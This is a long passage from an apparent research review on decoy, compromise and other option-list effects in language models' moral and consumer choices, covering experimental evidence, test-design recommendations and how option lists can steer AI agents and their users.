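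These dilemmas also could not easily show a compromise effect, because the new option takes the middle position instead of moving A or B there. The added options might still produce a similarity effect. For example, a compromise that lets the patient manage his own pills most of the time resembles plan A, and might take more choices from A than from B.

Choi and colleagues do not report how the odds between A and B changed from one menu to the other. Adding up the letters over all the dilemmas would not show this, because A may stand for honesty in one dilemma and loyalty in the next. A more useful measure would be how often a model switched between the two original options in dilemmas where it chose one of them from each menu. A model with a fixed ranking would never switch. GPT-5 chose an original option from 104 of the 307 four-option menus, 90 of which had human-written additions. Repeating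 the two-option questions would show how many switches to expect from chance or a change in the order of the options.

Even this count could miss an effect. A decoy or compromise effect should be largest when the model has no clear preference between A and B, and the dilemmas where a compromise wins may be mostly of that kind. The count leaves those dilemmas out, so it may cover mostly ones where the model has a settled preference. Experiments on people have produced clearer comparisons. Choi and colleagues cite a 2013 trolley study by Di Nucci in which the option of sacrificing oneself made people less willing to intervene in the standard dilemma.

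### Two, three or six moral foundations

Other researchers have varied the number of options without adding compromises. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) based their test on moral foundations theory, which traces most moral judgments to a few basic concerns, or foundations. They used care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. GPT-4o wrote 1,079 dilemmas, each with one action per foundation, under instructions to make all six actions equally compelling.

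Models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families saw each dilemma in four formats. They said whether they would take a single action, or chose one from two, three or all six actions. The researchers tested every combination, which took 42 questions per dilemma (6 single actions, 15 pairs, 20 triples and one with all six). They randomised the order of the options and varied the wording.

Models chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty, whether they had two, three or six actions to choose from. This held for every model except Llama 3 70B. It is good evidence that the number of options does not change the broad order of a model's values. Some of that order may come from the dataset, though. When the researchers checked how well the dilemmas represented each foundation, care was present in 1,068 of them and sanctity in only 803, so models may have passed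 over some sanctity options because they represented sanctity weakly.

The inconsistencies that the paper's title refers to are mainly between judging one action and choosing among several. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity action from several but agreed with it fairly often when asked about it alone. This is compatible with a fixed ranking, because a model can accept one action and still rank another higher. Llama 3 70B, in contrast, often chose the authority action from several but rejected it when asked about it alone. A fixed ranking can explain this too if the model ranks taking no action above all of them, since only the question about a single action allows that answer. But the model should then also reject the actions it passed over for the authority action when asked about each of them alone.

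IIA requires much more than a stable order. If a model chooses care over liberty 3 times to 1 and care over sanctity 9 times to 1, then under IIA the shares would be 69% for care, 23% for liberty and 8% for sanctity when all three are offered. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would keep the same order but change the odds considerably. Researchers would have to test the odds within each dilemma, because combining dilemmas can make IIA appear violated even when it holds in each one.

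Regularity is a simpler test for data like these, because combining dilemmas cannot create a violation of it. Across the whole collection, a model should not choose care more often when the options are care, fairness and liberty than when they are only care and fairness. Jotautaitė and colleagues compare the models' overall preferences and do not report this test. Even a violation would not be a decoy effect, because none of the actions in the dilemmas is meant to be dominated.

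### When pairs do not form a ranking

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Although it offered only two options at a time, the experiment can provide evidence about longer menus. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or a ban on physical harm. Six sets of situations differed in severity, and each set appeared in two orders, for 12 sets per model and 60 in all.

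The test checked whether each set of answers was transitive, meaning that the seven principles could be placed in one order. For every pair of principles, the models' probabilities had to agree with that order in at least half the cases. A stricter version required agreement in at least nine cases out of ten. A third version allowed a model to switch between several rankings.

| Condition | Sets that met it (of 60) |
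|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time | 36 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 |

GPT-5.2 supplied six of the eight sets that followed a ranking firmly. The condition for mixtures can be hard to meet even when the pairs fit one order. Suppose a model judges X worse than Y 90% of the time and Y worse than Z 90% of the time. If it picks one complete ranking for each answer, at most 10% of those rankings contradict the first judgment and at most 10% contradict the second, so it must judge X worse than Z at least 80% of the time. A figure of 60% would still fit a single order but not a mixture. Chawla and colleagues used a different standard when they found that several rankings often predict choices better than one, since rankings can be useful for prediction without reproducing the probabilities exactly.

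The 24 sets that did not fit even a loose ranking contain cycles, in which the model tends to judge X worse than Y, Y worse than Z and Z worse than X. If all three appear together, any order of their shares contradicts at least one of the pairs. A model with such a cycle must therefore violate IIA on the three-option menu, and this can be inferred from the pairs without testing that menu. The argument does not show which option would gain, and it does not predict a decoy effect.

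The order of presentation complicates this evidence. Reversing the two situations in each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok's ranking nearly reversed, and physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. A model that simply preferred whichever situation came first could produce this result if the prompts always listed the principles in the same sequence. Its ranking would look perfectly consistent but would reverse with the order. Some of the 36 successes and some of the cycles may therefore reflect position instead of morality.

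Chance alone is not a good explanation for the successes. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs in a set, only about one set in 416 would fit any ranking.

The paper also criticises the common practice of averaging. When the researchers averaged all 12 sets for each model, the results for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, close to the human pattern. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The researchers call the resulting ranking an artefact of averaging.

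That conclusion is right about what an average can prove, but it may undervalue averaging. Suppose a model would judge physical harm worse than disloyalty 60% of the time if position had no effect, but listing harm first adds 20 points and listing it second subtracts 20. The model will judge harm worse 80% of the time in the first order and 40% in the second. These results give opposite rankings, but their average of 60% recovers the preference that depends on content. Averaging over orders is therefore a reasonable way to remove this bias, though it doesn't show that the model will follow the average ranking in any particular conversation. Averaging over levels of severity can also hide real differences in how the model weighs serious and minor violations.

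All five models answered with their first token and without reasoning. Models that deliberate might form steadier rankings, or different ones.

### A value dilemma with a true decoy

None of the experiments on models adds an asymmetrically dominated option to a value dilemma, which would be the direct test. Choi and colleagues added options that serve both values, Jotautaitė and colleagues added options that serve other values, and the transitivity test added none. The hiring and product studies used dominated options, but their attributes were qualifications, prices and ratings, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to value dilemmas.

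In a related experiment, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added context irrelevant to the choice rather than extra options. They placed short stories or pictures before moral questions. The stories were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or a bad smell. In questions with a clearly better answer, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's average probability of following the moral rule by more than 30 points.

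Much of that drop may come from adding any text. Pleasant stories also lowered this model's score, and the average drop across the models was at most a little over 10 points compared with a neutral story. A decoy also lengthens the prompt, so a shift after adding one doesn't prove that dominance caused it. But Shaw and colleagues changed the setting and not the options, so their results don't show what a decoy would do.

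Dilemmas about honesty are a more promising starting point. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive action while increasing the loss that came with honesty. In one dilemma, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis. The employee can correct the mistake and lose a raise, or accept the praise. The raise varies from $1,000 to $100,000. Models favoured honesty in roughly 80% of cases when they had to answer at once, but less often as the loss grew.

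This design can be used to look for a price at which a model is nearly undecided, where a decoy is most likely to work. One possible decoy is to correct the manager a month later and lose the same raise. The immediate correction dominates this option because it costs the same and ends the false impression sooner. Accepting the praise does not dominate it, because accepting saves the raise but is less honest. If adding the late correction made the model choose the immediate one more often, that would be a decoy effect in a conflict between honesty and money.

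Yuan and colleagues also found that deceptive answers were much less stable than honest ones, which could imitate this effect. Rewording the dilemma, sampling the answer again or adding noise to the model's internal activity turned many deceptive answers into honest ones but changed few honest ones. Reasoning before answering also moved models toward honesty. Any disturbance, including a third option that the model ignores, might therefore seem to help the honest option. A decoy for deception is a more demanding test because it would have to move answers in the opposite direction. In such a decoy, the employee could accept the praise but give up half of the raise, which is no more honest than keeping the full amount and pays less.

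## How to design a value test that measures the effect of the option list

The same model can seem to have strong priorities or none, depending on whether the list of answers includes a neutral option. The clearest example is how much GPT-4o values lives in different countries.

### Lives in eleven countries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models two states of the world, labelled A and B, and asked which they would prefer. The models had to reply with one letter. The researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order, then fitted a score, called a utility, to every outcome. The further apart two utilities are, the more one-sided the choice between them tends to be. To compare countries, they varied the number of lives N and fitted a curve for each country X:

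U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The exchange rate between lives in two countries is the ratio at which their utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

This rate depends heavily on the slope a, which measures how strongly the model's answers depend on the number of lives. Suppose the utility of one life differs by 0.23 between the two countries. If the slope is 1 for both countries, the exchange rate is about 1.3 to 1, but if it is 0.1 for both, the rate is about 10 to 1. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak dependence on the number of lives.

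Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice caused the result. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries, three times in each direction, on two rating scales. On the four-point scale, which required the model to favour one side at least slightly, GPT-4o again valued some countries' lives above others. On the five-point scale, which added a midpoint for "no preference", it chose the midpoint every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50 on a range from 0 to 1.

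In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues kept the forced choice and did not cite this criticism. But they argue in an appendix that a forced choice can record indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They argue that the model expresses indifference by always answering A, and that averaging over the two orders correctly turns this into 50%.

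This is a fair defence against the charge that forced choice creates preferences. Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both directions, so a habit of favouring one side would have cancelled out. The ranking on their four-point scale therefore probably reflects something about the countries. The five-point result shows that GPT-4o avoids ranking them when it is not forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this, noting that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. A model with a weak preference between countries and a strong norm of treating lives as equal would produce both results.

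The five-point result also doesn't violate IIA, because IIA concerns the odds between the other answers and GPT-4o never chose any of them.

A better test would use unequal numbers. Researchers could keep the neutral answer and ask GPT-4o to choose between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person. A model that values all lives equally should save the ten and has no reason to answer "no preference". If the model really values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should be indifferent between these options, and it should save one Japanese person rather than five Americans.

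Other format details also matter. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions and reversed the direction of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, which is the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions. The number of points on the scale mattered less when the models rated job applicants' cover letters, where the average ratings on four-, five- and six-point scales had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.09. The effect of a neutral midpoint can therefore vary greatly between questions.

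### What "equal" and "depends" do to a ranking

*Mind the Gap* tested how neutral answers affect the choices of 24 models, using 16 values such as privacy and truthfulness. It measured stated preferences by asking the models which of two values should generally take priority, with no further details. It then measured revealed preferences by having them choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas that an AI system might face. It ranked the 16 values by each measure and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. In some conditions, the models could also give a neutral answer, either "equal preference" or "depends".

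| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| forced choice | forced choice | varied widely between models |
| neutral answers allowed | forced choice | higher, e.g. from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| neutral answers allowed | neutral answers allowed | near zero or negative for many models |

Leaving neutral answers out of the rankings explains the improvement in the second row. Without any context, "it depends" is a sensible reply to a question about whether privacy or justice matters more. A model that has to choose anyway may pick almost at random, and those picks add noise to its ranking. When neutral answers were allowed, models chose them for 48% to 100% of the abstract questions.

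The third row is weaker evidence that models act against their stated values. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, so their revealed rankings were based on few choices and will correlate poorly with any other ranking. The dilemmas on which they did choose may also have been unusual.

A test should count the two neutral answers, "equal preference" and "depends", separately. "Equal preference" indicates a tie, while "depends" may mean that the model would have a clear preference if it knew more. If a dilemma gets many "depends" answers, adding the missing details may be better than discarding the dilemma.

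A test for decoys should force a choice in its main condition. Decoys work best when the chooser is nearly undecided, and a model is likely to give a neutral answer in exactly those dilemmas if it can. A separate run that allows neutral answers would show how often the model has a preference at all. If GPT-4o answers "equal" in 90% of the dilemmas, a decoy effect in the forced version reflects how the model breaks ties and reveals little about its firm priorities.

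### Choosing the dilemmas

In the example of the employee who is praised for a colleague's analysis, option A is to correct the manager at once and lose the raise, and option B is to accept the praise and keep the raise. Researchers can change the size of the raise until the model chooses each option about half the time. They would need many dilemmas with an adjustable feature like this. They might keep those in which the model chooses A between 30% and 70% of the time, then measure that share again with new answers, because some dilemmas will have fallen in that range by chance.

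Each option's share of the choices should be close to even in each order of the options, not only on average. Yin and colleagues asked three models to pick the better of two similar paint colours for a child's room. At temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, every model picked the same position at least 98% of the time. Each colour therefore won about half the time, as if the models had no preference. But at temperature 1, where answers vary more, eight of the 12 combinations of model and colour quality showed a significant preference for one colour.

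A model can prefer one option and still always choose whichever is listed first, if the preference is weaker than its bias toward the first position. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this pattern as indifference, which could overlook weak preferences. They would have detected some of these, however, because they sampled at temperature 1.

A strong position habit can also hide a decoy effect. Suppose a decoy would raise the target's share from 50% to 60% in a model with no such habit, a shift of about 0.4 in log odds. If the model picks the first option 98% of the time, the same shift in log odds raises the target's average share over both orders to only 50.8%. Averaging over orders removes the bias toward one option, but it doesn't make the decoy effect easier to detect. If the model's answer probabilities are available, researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the shift in log odds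 separately for each order.

### Decoys and controls

Each dilemma needs six menus. All of them contain A and B, and five add a third option.

| Added option | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | the shares without a third option |
| Decoy for A | Correct the manager in a month and lose the same raise. | whether a dominated option helps A |
| Decoy for B | Accept the praise but take only half of the raise. | whether a dominated option helps B |
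| Filler | Accept the praise but turn down the raise. | the effect of any bad third option |
| Paraphrase of A | Tell the manager today who did the work, and forgo the raise. | the effect of similar wording |
| Paraphrase of B | Take the credit, along with the higher salary. | the effect of similar wording |

Before testing any model, researchers should ask people to compare the options on one value at a time. For the first decoy, raters should agree that a late correction is less honest than an immediate one but more honest than accepting the praise. The second decoy is more likely to fail this check, because some raters may see giving up half the raise as a partial apology, and so as more honest than keeping all of it. If many do, researchers should rewrite the decoy, because B no longer dominates it. The filler could fail in the same way.

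The model's choices must also show that the target dominates the decoy. In two-option questions, the model should almost always choose the target over the decoy, but choose the competitor over the decoy much less often.

The main comparison is between the two decoy menus. Both have three options and are about the same length, so any general effect of adding an option cancels out. If the model chooses A more often with A's decoy than with B's, that is a decoy effect, and if it chooses A less often, that is a repulsion effect. If A's share rises by the same amount on every three-option menu, longer menus favour A for some other reason.

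The filler is worse than both A and B, so it should help neither. If it shifts choices toward A as much as A's decoy does, asymmetric dominance is not the cause. A decoy also repeats much of its target's wording, and the paraphrases test whether this repetition alone helps the target. If it did, a paraphrase of A would raise the odds of A over B. In the Jev experiment, a paraphrase instead took probability from the label it copied, so researchers should also report the combined share of the original and its paraphrase.

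For every menu, researchers should report the target's absolute share, to test regularity, and its relative share, to test IIA.

The researchers should settle the test's design, including the rule for excluding dilemmas, before collecting answers. Khan and colleagues recommend pre-registering value tests because reporting only selected formats can give a misleading picture of a model.

### Orders and labels

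A test with three options should use all six possible orders, because the order of target and decoy affected the size of the decoy effect in people. A common shortcut is to rotate the list, which puts each option in each position once with only three orders. With a decoy D, these would be A-B-D, B-D-A and D-A-B, so D would come after B in two orders but after A in only one.

The letters beside the options can affect a model's choices more than the options' positions do. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including experiments by Zheng and colleagues. Moving the letters to different positions barely changed how unevenly models chose among the options, but removing the letters made the choices much more even, lowering GPT-3.5's unevenness score from 5.5 to 1.0. Answering without letters also lowered accuracy, by 2 points on one standard test and 7 on another.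 Telling a model that the order was random did not remove the bias. The safest method is to keep the letters but assign them independently of position, so that the first option is sometimes C.

Didenko and colleagues' test shows why a fixed order is risky. It measures cultural values with 224 short scenarios, each with two options. One option counts toward a score for secular values or for what the researchers call emancipative values, such as autonomy and equality. An automated check could classify 141 of the scenarios, and the counted option came second in 129 of those. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score as secular and emancipative. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but the researchers kept no record of how many scenarios or models it covered.

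Each dilemma needs 32 prompts because the two-option menu appears in two orders and each of the other menus appears in six. Running each prompt twice brings this to 64 requests, and the differences between identical runs show how much the answers vary by chance, as in the Jev study. With 390 dilemmas, the test takes about 25,000 requests per model.

### How many dilemmas

The figure of 390 comes from a standard formula for comparing two shares, p₁ and p₂:

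n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent choices in each condition. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For shares of 50% and 60%, the result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly different version of the formula gives 388, so 390 is a reasonable target.

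Smaller effects require many more choices.

| Target's share without and with a decoy | Independent choices per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | about 390 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 53% | about 4,350 |

The first row matches the average effect in the large registered report on consumer products. The last row is close to the effect that Hao and Lewis found in people facing moral dilemmas, so a test with 390 choices could easily miss a decoy effect that small.

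Comparing the two decoy menus with each other reduces the number of choices needed. If each decoy shifts choices by 10 points toward its target, A gets 60% on one menu and 40% on the other. Detecting this 20-point difference takes about 95 choices per menu. A test of regularity still needs the larger number, because it compares a decoy menu with the two-option menu.

Repeating a dilemma adds little information because answers to the same dilemma tend to agree. Asking 13 dilemmas 30 times each may save work and also produces 390 answers, but they are worth fewer than 390 independent answers. The design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), measures this loss, where m is the number of answers per dilemma and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same dilemma. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

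Didenko and colleagues asked 20 models each scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature zero, and found a median correlation of 0.985 between repeated answers to the same scenario. With 30 repeats, that correlation gives a design effect of about 29.6, so 390 answers provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The study collected between 6,338 and 11,200 answers per model, but the median effective sample size was only 227, about the number of scenarios.

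The loss is smaller at temperature 1 and in dilemmas where the answers split almost evenly, because the answers then vary more. Repeats can give a precise estimate of a decoy's effect in one such dilemma, but they don't show what its effect would be in others. Suppose the true effect varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 13 dilemmas, the standard error of the average effect can't fall below 15/√13, or 4.2 points, however often the researchers repeat the questions. With 390 dilemmas, that minimum falls to 0.8 points.

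The dilemmas must also differ in substance. If researchers make 390 versions of 13 stories by changing only the names and sums of money, a decoy will probably affect the model's choices similarly in all versions of the same story. Researchers should then treat each story as one unit in the analysis.

### Averaging, scoring options alone and open answers

A researcher who wants to know which value a model puts first, without the influence of any one menu, can average over many menus. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* suggests doing this with random subsets of the options, though the researchers have not yet tried it. Averaging preserves the conflict between the values, because the model still has to choose. But the result depends on which menus are included. If twice as many contain a decoy for A as for B, the average will lean toward A for a model that responds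 to decoys.

An average can also describe behaviour that no user will see. A model that chooses honesty 70% of the time on one menu and 30% on another averages 50%, the same as a model that always splits evenly. Researchers should therefore report both the average share of choices a value receives and how much that share varies between menus. Yin and colleagues similarly object to averaging over option orders, because a model that always picks the first option gives every option the same average score, which hides any weak preference. They recommend sampling many answers at a higher temperature.

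Another approach is to score each option alone, so that the other options can't influence the answer. In the Jev experiment, adding options had almost no effect on these scores, typically no more than 0.02 in log odds. But the method lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points overall, and by almost 16 points with 128 options.

Value dilemmas have no correct answers, so scoring options separately creates a different problem. A model asked separately about honesty and about keeping the raise may approve of both, which doesn't show which one it would prioritize. Khan and colleagues saw a milder form of this when models judged pairs of cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Direct comparisons produced a wider range of preferences, while separate ratings left most differences close to zero. Separate scores are useful for finding options a model considers unacceptable, but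 they are a poor way to learn which of two acceptable options it would choose.

Open-ended questions let the model propose its own course of action instead of choosing from the researcher's list, which is closer to how people use chatbots. However, a person or model then has to sort the answers into categories, and those categories are an option list for the sorter. Many answers may also fit neither side. Didenko and colleagues cite a check of an earlier value test in which five of GPT-4's six free-text answers were balanced between the two sides. They also cite an experiment that ranked the same models' values using a questionnaire and using free-text responses to situations. The median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.04, so open answers cannot simply replace forced choices.

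Open answers are more useful at the start of a test. If a model often proposes a compromise that the researchers hadn't thought of, its choices from a menu without that compromise may be weak evidence of how it would handle the dilemma in practice. Researchers can add the compromise to one version of the menu and compare the odds that the model chooses A over B with and without it.

If a product will always offer the model the same list of options, researchers should test that list, because its effects on the model's choices will be part of the product's behaviour. Forced choices from several different lists are better evidence for a general claim that a model puts one value above another, provided the ranking holds on every list.

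## Using the option list to steer a model or its user

Someone who controls a list of options can influence a choice without lying about any of them. An outsider can add an option to a list that a language model chooses from, or a model can draw up the list that a person chooses from. In the care-plan example, a nursing company that wants the assistant to recommend its daily visits (plan B) could also submit plan D, a slightly worse version of the same service. Or the assistant could show the patient plans A, B and D, and the patient might pick B because it looks good beside D.

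### Why anyone would submit a weaker option

If a recruiter shows a decoy effect, a job applicant can raise their first CV's chances by filing a second, weaker one. A rise from 50% to 60% would win the applicant one more job in every ten close contests, in return for filling in another form. If Luce's rule held, the applicant would gain little, because few recruiters would pick the second CV and it would slightly reduce the first one's chances. The hiring experiment suggests that adding a weaker CV could have worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

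An applicant would still need a false name or a willing friend, because employers can spot two CVs under one name. The weaker CV would also have to pass the first round of screening to appear beside the strongest competitor. In a large pool, many candidates will be better than the decoy in every respect, so the decoy won't favour the applicant over them. The trick therefore suits short final lists of similar candidates. A recruitment agency that draws up such a list, and earns a fee if the employer hires its candidate, is better placed to use the trick than any applicant.

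Sellers can add options more easily because shops expect them to offer several versions of a product. A headphone maker could list a second pair at the same price with a shorter battery life. If an AI agent buys the worse pair, the seller still gets paid. The extra listing may also push a rival further down the page, so a rise in sales would not prove that a decoy effect had occurred, but the seller doesn't need to know the cause to keep the listing.

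The advantage might disappear if every seller did this. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found this pattern with a different tactic. They asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. The models always chose the well-known brand. When one invented brand added claims of clinical evidence to its description, the well-known brand's share fell to 20%. When all nine did so, it recovered to 94%. Chu and Hou did not test decoys, but decoys could produce a similar contest, in which rival decoys cancel out but no seller can safely remove theirs.

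### What shopping agents have responded to

Three sets of experiments from 2025 show that AI agents are easy to steer when they choose for someone else, but the experiments mostly tested influences other than decoys.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of eight products | position, price, ratings, reviews, badges, descriptions | not in the main experiments |
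| Pairs of products | price, ratings, order, endorsements and other sales messages | no |
| Baskets of prizes | defaults, suggestions, cost of information | no |

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES, which showed products in a grid. They randomised the page and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something suitable for a typical person. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. They also estimated that moving a product from the bottom right corner of the grid to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it.

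They analysed these choices with a formula of the same form as Luce's rule, which assumes IIA, so the analysis could not have revealed a menu effect even if one had occurred.

In another test, more relevant to decoys, they offered products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. That product dominated the others, yet GPT-4.1 chose a different one about 15% of the time and Claude about 29%. An agent that misses such a small difference may choose a decoy over the product it was meant to help. Larger rating differences greatly reduced these errors, so a seller would probably need a clearly worse decoy.

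The experiments on pairs used software that edits web pages before an agent sees them. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) told agents based on 17 models to add the better of two products to a shopping cart. Some pages carried an added message, such as a claim that the product was a best seller. When the products had the same price and rating, the messages shifted choices toward the product with the message by an average of 56 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53 for GPT-5. When price and rating could differ, the shifts were 37 and 13 points. People saw only pairs whose price and rating could differ, and their choices shifted by about 10 points.

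For most of the models, then, the messages worked best when little else separated the products, which is also when a decoy should work best. But the experiment offered only two products at a time, and a decoy requires a third. A small follow-up tested the same influences with three products, but none of them was a decoy.

In the third experiment, from *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), eight older models played a game in which players choose between baskets of prizes and pay to see what is inside. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people chose it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. The researchers added a sixth basket to the rounds with a suggestion, but they did not design it to be worse than another basket.

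These results make it plausible that a planted decoy would influence an agent, but they are not evidence that it would. An agent that follows an "Overall Pick" badge is responding to a claim about the product. A decoy involves no such claim and works only if the agent compares the products. The 2025 study by Bösch mentioned earlier provides more direct evidence, since it found a decoy effect in agents that operate websites.

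### A simulated market with an assumed decoy effect

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a shopping platform with decoys, but without querying a language model. Six sellers compete to be chosen by a shopping agent. The agent scores each product on its quality and price, plus bonuses that represent biases. It then follows Luce's rule, choosing each product with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

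The decoy is one of these bonuses. When the platform uses one, the highest bidder's product gets an extra 0.4 points. This multiplies the product's odds against any other by e^0.4, or about 1.5, so an even split between two products would become 60% to 40%. If all six products started with equal scores, the bonus would raise the favoured product's share from 17% to 23%. The simulation never adds an inferior product to the page. The decoy's effect is built in as an assumption, so the simulation cannot test whether decoys work.

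The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error which actions earn them the most. When all the biases are active, consumers lose 37% of their surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price). Decoys contribute almost nothing to this loss. With only the decoy bonus active, consumers do 0.7% better than in a fair market, compared with 0.5% better when no bias is active. Adding decoys to the other three biases lowers the loss from 37.5% to 37.1%.

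The contribution is small partly because of the sizes chosen for the bonuses. A product in first position gets 1.3 points, enough to turn an even split into 79% to 21%. The simulation suggests that if position matters this much, a platform can profit from it without decoys. The simulation is weak evidence about a recruiter's randomly ordered shortlist, where no one can buy the top position.

### Advice that made a decoy more effective

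A model can also pass a decoy's influence on to the person it advises. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested this in August 2025. In its study *How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States chose a magazine subscription modelled on the offer from *The Economist*. Online access cost $59, and print with online access cost $125. Half the participants could also choose the decoy, print alone for $125.

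BIT randomly assigned people to four groups. One group had no model, and another could consult Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third group saw its advice before they could answer. The fourth group had a model that BIT instructed to ask questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving an answer. The table shows roughly how many people in each group chose the cheap subscription, calculated from BIT's regression.

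| Group | Without decoy | With decoy | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78% | 68% | 10 |
| Advice available | 83% | 65% | 18 |
| Advice shown | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| Reflective questions | 81% | 64% | 17 |

The decoy effect was larger among people who saw the model's advice, although BIT had expected the model to reduce it. The fall was 20 points larger than among people without a model, a clearly significant difference. The difference was smaller for people who could choose whether to consult the model, and it was not significant at the 5% level for those who got reflective questions.

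A fall in the cheap option's share does not necessarily show a decoy effect, because some people may choose the decoy itself. In the group without a model, the decoy did not increase the target's share, so at least 10% of that group must have chosen the decoy, print alone, perhaps because they saw no value in online access or answered carelessly. In the group that saw the model's advice, the target's share must have risen unless about 30% chose print alone, which is unlikely because the model recommended the target.

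BIT's own tests of the model suggest how this happened. With two subscriptions, the model sometimes warned that the expensive one was there as an anchor to influence the buyer, and so pushed people toward the cheap one. With three, it could correctly identify the decoy and explain that the decoy pushes people toward the target, but it then called the target the most logical choice "based on a direct comparison". About a third of the 20-point difference comes from the advice given with two subscriptions, and two thirds from the advice given with three.

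The main weakness is that people dropped out at different rates. In the group without a model, 94% of those who started finished, compared with only 70% in the group that saw advice. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropouts could have reversed some of its results. The estimate was nearly the same among all 4,516 people who answered the subscription question, including those who left later, which is reassuring but doesn't account for people who left before reaching the question.

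The same model helped people in other parts of the experiment. In the group that saw its advice, the effect of money already spent on a meeting room fell from 29 points to 16. The particular advice about the subscription may therefore have been the problem, and a different model or prompt might have reduced the decoy effect. Any influence also seems to have been short-lived, because the decoy effect did not differ significantly between the groups when participants later chose gym classes without a model.

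### Models that write the menu

The researchers wrote the option list in BIT's experiment, but when someone asks a chatbot for recommendations, the model usually writes it. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, argue that this makes models "emergent choice architects". A choice architect decides which options people see, how many and in what order. A shop manager does this with known products and a search engine with existing pages, whereas a language model can produce a short list from its training without anyone having selected the items.

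Malthouse and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for recommendations in five categories, such as coffee makers and boat cruises. Because the same question can produce a different list each time, they repeated the questions many times to estimate how often each brand appears. The models often left out established brands, and mentioning the buyer's needs changed which brands appeared. The study did not measure how the lists affected people's choices or check whether any listed option was a decoy.

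Researchers could adapt this method to values by asking a model many times for three ways to care for the heart patient, then having people judge whether any plan is clearly worse than only one of the others. If the inferior plans nearly always resembled the nursing plan, the model's lists might steer patients toward health even if the model never recommended a plan. This could happen unintentionally, because a model asked for three options may produce only two good ones and fill the last place with a weaker version of one of them.

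Omission is a more powerful form of influence, because a patient cannot choose a plan that the model never mentions. It is also harder to detect from a single list, because a reader can see that plan D is worse than plan B but not that a simpler prescription is missing.

### Removing decoys and scoring options separately

The most direct defence is to delete dominated options before the model or the person sees the list. For products with comparable attributes, a short program can do this by checking every pair. If the decoy is the only addition, the filtered list is the same as it would have been without the decoy, so the decoy cannot affect the choice.

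A separate program or request should delete the decoy before the model chooses. Asking one model to find the decoy and then choose leaves the decoy in its prompt, and the advice in BIT's experiment shows that a model can recognise a decoy and still recommend its target.

A seller can get around a strict rule for deleting dominated options by making the decoy slightly better in one way, such as one dollar cheaper. The software could ignore small differences, but it would then also delete options that a few buyers might reasonably want. Either way, the rule wouldn't remove extreme options that make the target look like a compromise, because no other option dominates them.

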